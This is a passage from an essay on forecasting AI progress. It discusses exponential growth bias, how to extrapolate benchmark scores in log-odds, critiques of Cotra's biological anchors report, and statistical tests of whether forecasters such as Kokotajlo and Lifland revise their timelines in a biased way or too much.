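with β typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at every step, a β of 0.2 means that people expect growth of about 15% a step. After ten steps they expect a fourfold rise, when the true rise is 1,024-fold.

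Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of this bias borrow more and save less. They found little evidence that the pattern merely reflected a lack of financial sophistication.

People estimate growth much more accurately when they see it as a doubling time. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. Some saw the daily growth rate and others saw the equivalent doubling time.

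| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given daily growth | Median answer, given doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases if the disease spreads slowly (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases if it spreads fast (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast spread to the slow one | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

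The last row shows that people underestimated how much a lower growth rate would change the outcome even more than they underestimated the growth itself. Someone with this bias would expect too little from AI if progress continued, and would also underestimate how much a slowdown would change the outcome.

Charts with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line, help too. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment with 122 people, found that predictions from such charts were nearly correct, while predictions from ordinary charts were far too low. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that mathematical knowledge also reduced the bias. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar) found that falling series are easier to predict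 as well. A forecaster might therefore do better by extrapolating the falling cost of a fixed level of performance than by extrapolating rising performance.

Professional AI forecasters regularly work with doubling times and logarithmic charts, so the bias should affect them less than it affects the public. It may still affect panels that answer many questions quickly. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, an increase of 15 minutes a month. With that constant increase, it would reach eight hours in mid-2028, and their median date for eight hours was 2028. The experts' median was 2030, later than a straight line through their own 2026 forecast would give. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the answers look very much like linear extrapolation.

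### Todd's two mistakes

Todd blames two errors for most of the forecasts that were too slow. One was forecasting halfway between the older trend and the faster one, which was reasonable at first because the two trends take time to diverge. If two horizons start at the same length, and one doubles every four months and the other every seven, the faster-growing one is only 1.6 times as long after six months but 2.4 times as long after a year. Todd had switched to the faster trend by the end of 2025, about as soon as the data clearly favoured it, and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

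Todd gave too little weight to further acceleration, and this omission is harder to defend. A forecaster who considers only the old rate and the current one will treat the current rate as the upper limit, but if they also consider a still faster rate, the current one becomes the middle option.

Todd's other mistake was to misjudge the size of steps on a benchmark. A common way to compare them is to convert each score *p* into log-odds:

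ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds. A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, which is nearly the same, but a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. The table shows what the next score would be under three rules if the last step was from 2% to 4%.

| Current score | Add the same number of points | Double the score | Add the same log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
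| 30% | 32% | 60% | 47% |
| 60% | 62% | Impossible | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | Impossible | 95% |

Extrapolating by doubling works only while scores are low. Extrapolating in log-odds keeps forecasts below 100%, and it did fairly well on FrontierMath. The best models solved less than 2% of its problems when it came out in November 2024, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives about 65% in percentage points and about 86% in log-odds, and the actual score was 94%. Todd made the forecast in August 2025, before the end-of-2025 score existed, so this example illustrates the method, not what Todd should have predicted.

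**Log-odds also mislead in some cases.** They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so they can't measure the change from no correct answers to the first one. On a test with 15 problems, a single lucky answer can look like a large advance. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, which the forecaster has to subtract before converting. Faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%. The rule also assumes a fairly smooth range of difficulty. If a test has many easy problems and a few extremely hard ones, the score will rise quickly and then stall.

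### The "biological anchors" estimate

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when someone could afford it. Its median forecast was around 2050. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, but later estimates for language models were closer to a threefold gain each year. A thousandfold gain takes 20 to 30 years at the first rate and about six at the second.

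A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that social pressure had more or less predetermined the conclusion. On this view, if Cotra had chosen a faster rate of algorithmic progress, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. The commenter did not allege deliberate deception. The main evidence was that Cotra later moved to earlier dates, as people around Cotra were also doing, and attributed this mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

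Another participant replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so Cotra had little choice of estimates. Cotra had rounded the study's result towards slower progress and said so, but rounding the other way would still have given a date much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's update listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date from the start.

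The answer shows that social pressure could have affected the estimate, but not that it did. Cotra's later revision would have gone the same way if Cotra and everyone else had been learning from the same arguments. The commenter conceded that the theory is worryingly hard to disprove. A forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing the inputs before seeing the resulting date. Lifland and colleagues tried this in August 2026, though they admitted they might have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen one simplified model's results before setting some of his inputs.

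### Testing the direction of errors

Scores on resolved questions can reveal a bias even if its cause is unknown. If a forecaster's medians are unbiased, about half of the outcomes should be faster than the median. With 20 independent questions, chance alone would make 15 or more outcomes faster only 2% of the time. Todd's five formal forecasts are far too few for this test. Two were wrong, both too slow, but two misses would be on the same side half the time by chance.

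A long record of underestimating benchmark progress doesn't show that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is too late. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and still give a late date, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. How well benchmarks measure that progress is a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away, and scores on benchmark questions can't settle it.

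**The way a forecaster's probabilities change provides a test before the outcome is known.** Today's probability of a fixed event should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities:

*P*(today) = average of *P*(tomorrow)

Suppose that a forecaster gives TED-AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and that a company will release a new model next month. There is a 30% chance that the model will do extremely well, in which case the forecaster will move to 61%. Otherwise the forecaster will move to 31%. The average is

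0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 31% = 40%

The next revision will probably be downward, but the forecast isn't biased, because an upward revision, though less likely, would be more than twice as large. Someone who reasons correctly can therefore sometimes predict the direction of their next revision. But if they expect the average revision to be above or below zero, they should change the forecast now.

### Why a median date is a poor substitute

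Forecasters usually publish a median date rather than the probability of a fixed event, and a median can move predictably even when the forecast is unbiased. Suppose AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The median is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later every year that AI doesn't arrive. The chance that AI does arrive balances this drift, but once it arrives there is no date left to revise, so a list of past revisions includes only the years in which it didn't.

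A small change in probability can also produce a large change in the median. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project translated these forecasts into medians of roughly 2070 and 2050, so a ten-point increase in probability moved the median about 20 years earlier.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved a related result for expected values. If we don't know how uncertain a person is, we can't call any sequence of their expected values irrational, however much it swings. Probabilities are easier to test because they must stay between 0 and 1, which gives every change a known scale.

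### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published one of the longest records of revised dates. The table gives median dates for TED-AI or, in the earlier years, for something close to it. The April 2026 dates are based on the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
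| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates kept getting earlier, in August 2026 and again in November, when Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

The forecasters who pushed back their dates in 2025 gave different reasons. Kokotajlo moved his to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real jobs, and suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to it. Lifland moved his back two years in July, after corrections to the *AI 2027* model and METR's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the scenario's most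 likely year with the new medians.

Both forecasters tend to revise in the same direction several times in a row. Across all his published changes since 2018, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. Eight of the ten revisions after the first went the same way as the one before. If a coin toss decided each direction, this would happen about 5% of the time.

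The pattern suggests that each revision was too small, so the next one had to move further in the same direction. It doesn't show a lasting bias towards dates that are too early or too late, since the runs went both ways. The evidence is also weaker than the 5% figure implies. Medians drift later as time passes, neighbouring revisions draw on some of the same evidence, and Lifland's revisions are not a separate test because the two forecasters work together.

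One input supports the idea that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved too slowly. In January 2026, both still used a median doubling time of 5.5 months for the time horizon, halfway between the old figure of seven months and the recent figure of four. In April, Kokotajlo changed it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They had made the same compromise as Todd but kept it longer.

Other forecasters changed direction at similar times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), a LessWrong post, collected repeated forecasts from people who had stated their uncertainty. Most moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, Amodei, the Metaculus crowd and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The forecasters used different definitions of human-level AI, and the post grouped their forecasts into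 four rough dates. Still, the similar timing suggests that they were reacting to the same news or to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

### Whether forecasters change their minds too much

A forecaster can also swing too far in response to each piece of news. Augenblick and Rabin measure this by adding up the squares of the changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. For anyone who updates correctly, the two are linked:

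average movement = average fall in uncertainty

A person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain. If they start at 50%, the squared changes in their probability should add up to an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by the time they know the answer.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2025. For illustration, suppose that his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 was 50% then, fell to 15% a year later, and was back at 50% in November 2026. The total movement would be 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245, nearly all the movement expected over the whole life of a forecast that starts at 50%, yet he would be no more certain than when he started. That much movement would not be enough to show that he updated incorrectly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the total movement of someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly will exceed about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and they believe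 the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take more than five such round trips.

Larger samples do show excessive movement. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Some people's forecasts consistently moved more than others'. But in a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once the researchers had removed very rapid price changes.

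Forecasters can revise too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment, betting markets and financial markets. The AI forecasts could fit it too. METR's small early experiment on programmers contributed to a two-year delay in Lifland's date, while two years of faster growth in time horizons did not displace a compromise estimate until April 2026. This is only one reading of a short record, since Lifland's delay also reflected errors in the model.

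The movement test detects swings in a forecast, but not bias towards fast or slow progress. A forecaster who raises a probability by one point every month will pass it easily, even though the next change is predictable. Detecting directional bias requires checking the scores or the average direction of revisions.

### Two checks on an argument

Most people in the debate publish too few probabilities for these tests. Readers can still ask whether someone would accept the same kind of argument for the opposite conclusion. Someone who dismissed the rapid growth of time horizons in 2026 because METR's tasks are unlike real work should not have treated GPT-5's modest horizon in 2025 as proof of a slowdown. Anyone who relies on Anthropic's staff surveys should consider the experiments in which AI tools helped little.

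Kokotajlo and colleagues applied this check to their own argument. They saw some evidence for early dates in the fact that researchers at AI companies expected AI to automate AI research soon. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected this, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would happen soon.

The reasoning is valid, but hearing researchers say this is much weaker evidence than hearing nobody say it would be. Suppose some researchers would say this in 99% of cases if automation were near, and in 90% of cases if it were not. If the odds start even, hearing them say it raises the chance that automation is near to only 52%, whereas hearing nobody say it would lower the chance to 9%. Kokotajlo and colleagues accordingly gave these claims little weight, and noted that many other researchers had longer timelines.

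Readers can also check whether a forecaster said beforehand what would change their mind. Lifland and colleagues did this implicitly with their August 2026 model, which gave so little probability to the acceleration METR later estimated that they could not easily claim to have expected it. They changed their dates within days of the estimate.

A useful commitment names a measurement, a date and the size of the revision in each case. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030 might say that it will fall to 45% if the best 80% time horizon is below 12 hours in mid-2027. If there is a 40% chance of that result, the forecaster must also be ready to move to 70% if the horizon is longer, because

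0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 70% = 60%

A sceptic who plans to become more doubtful after a bad result but to change nothing after a good one fails the revision test before any result arrives. So does an enthusiast who would become more confident after a good result but explain away a bad one.
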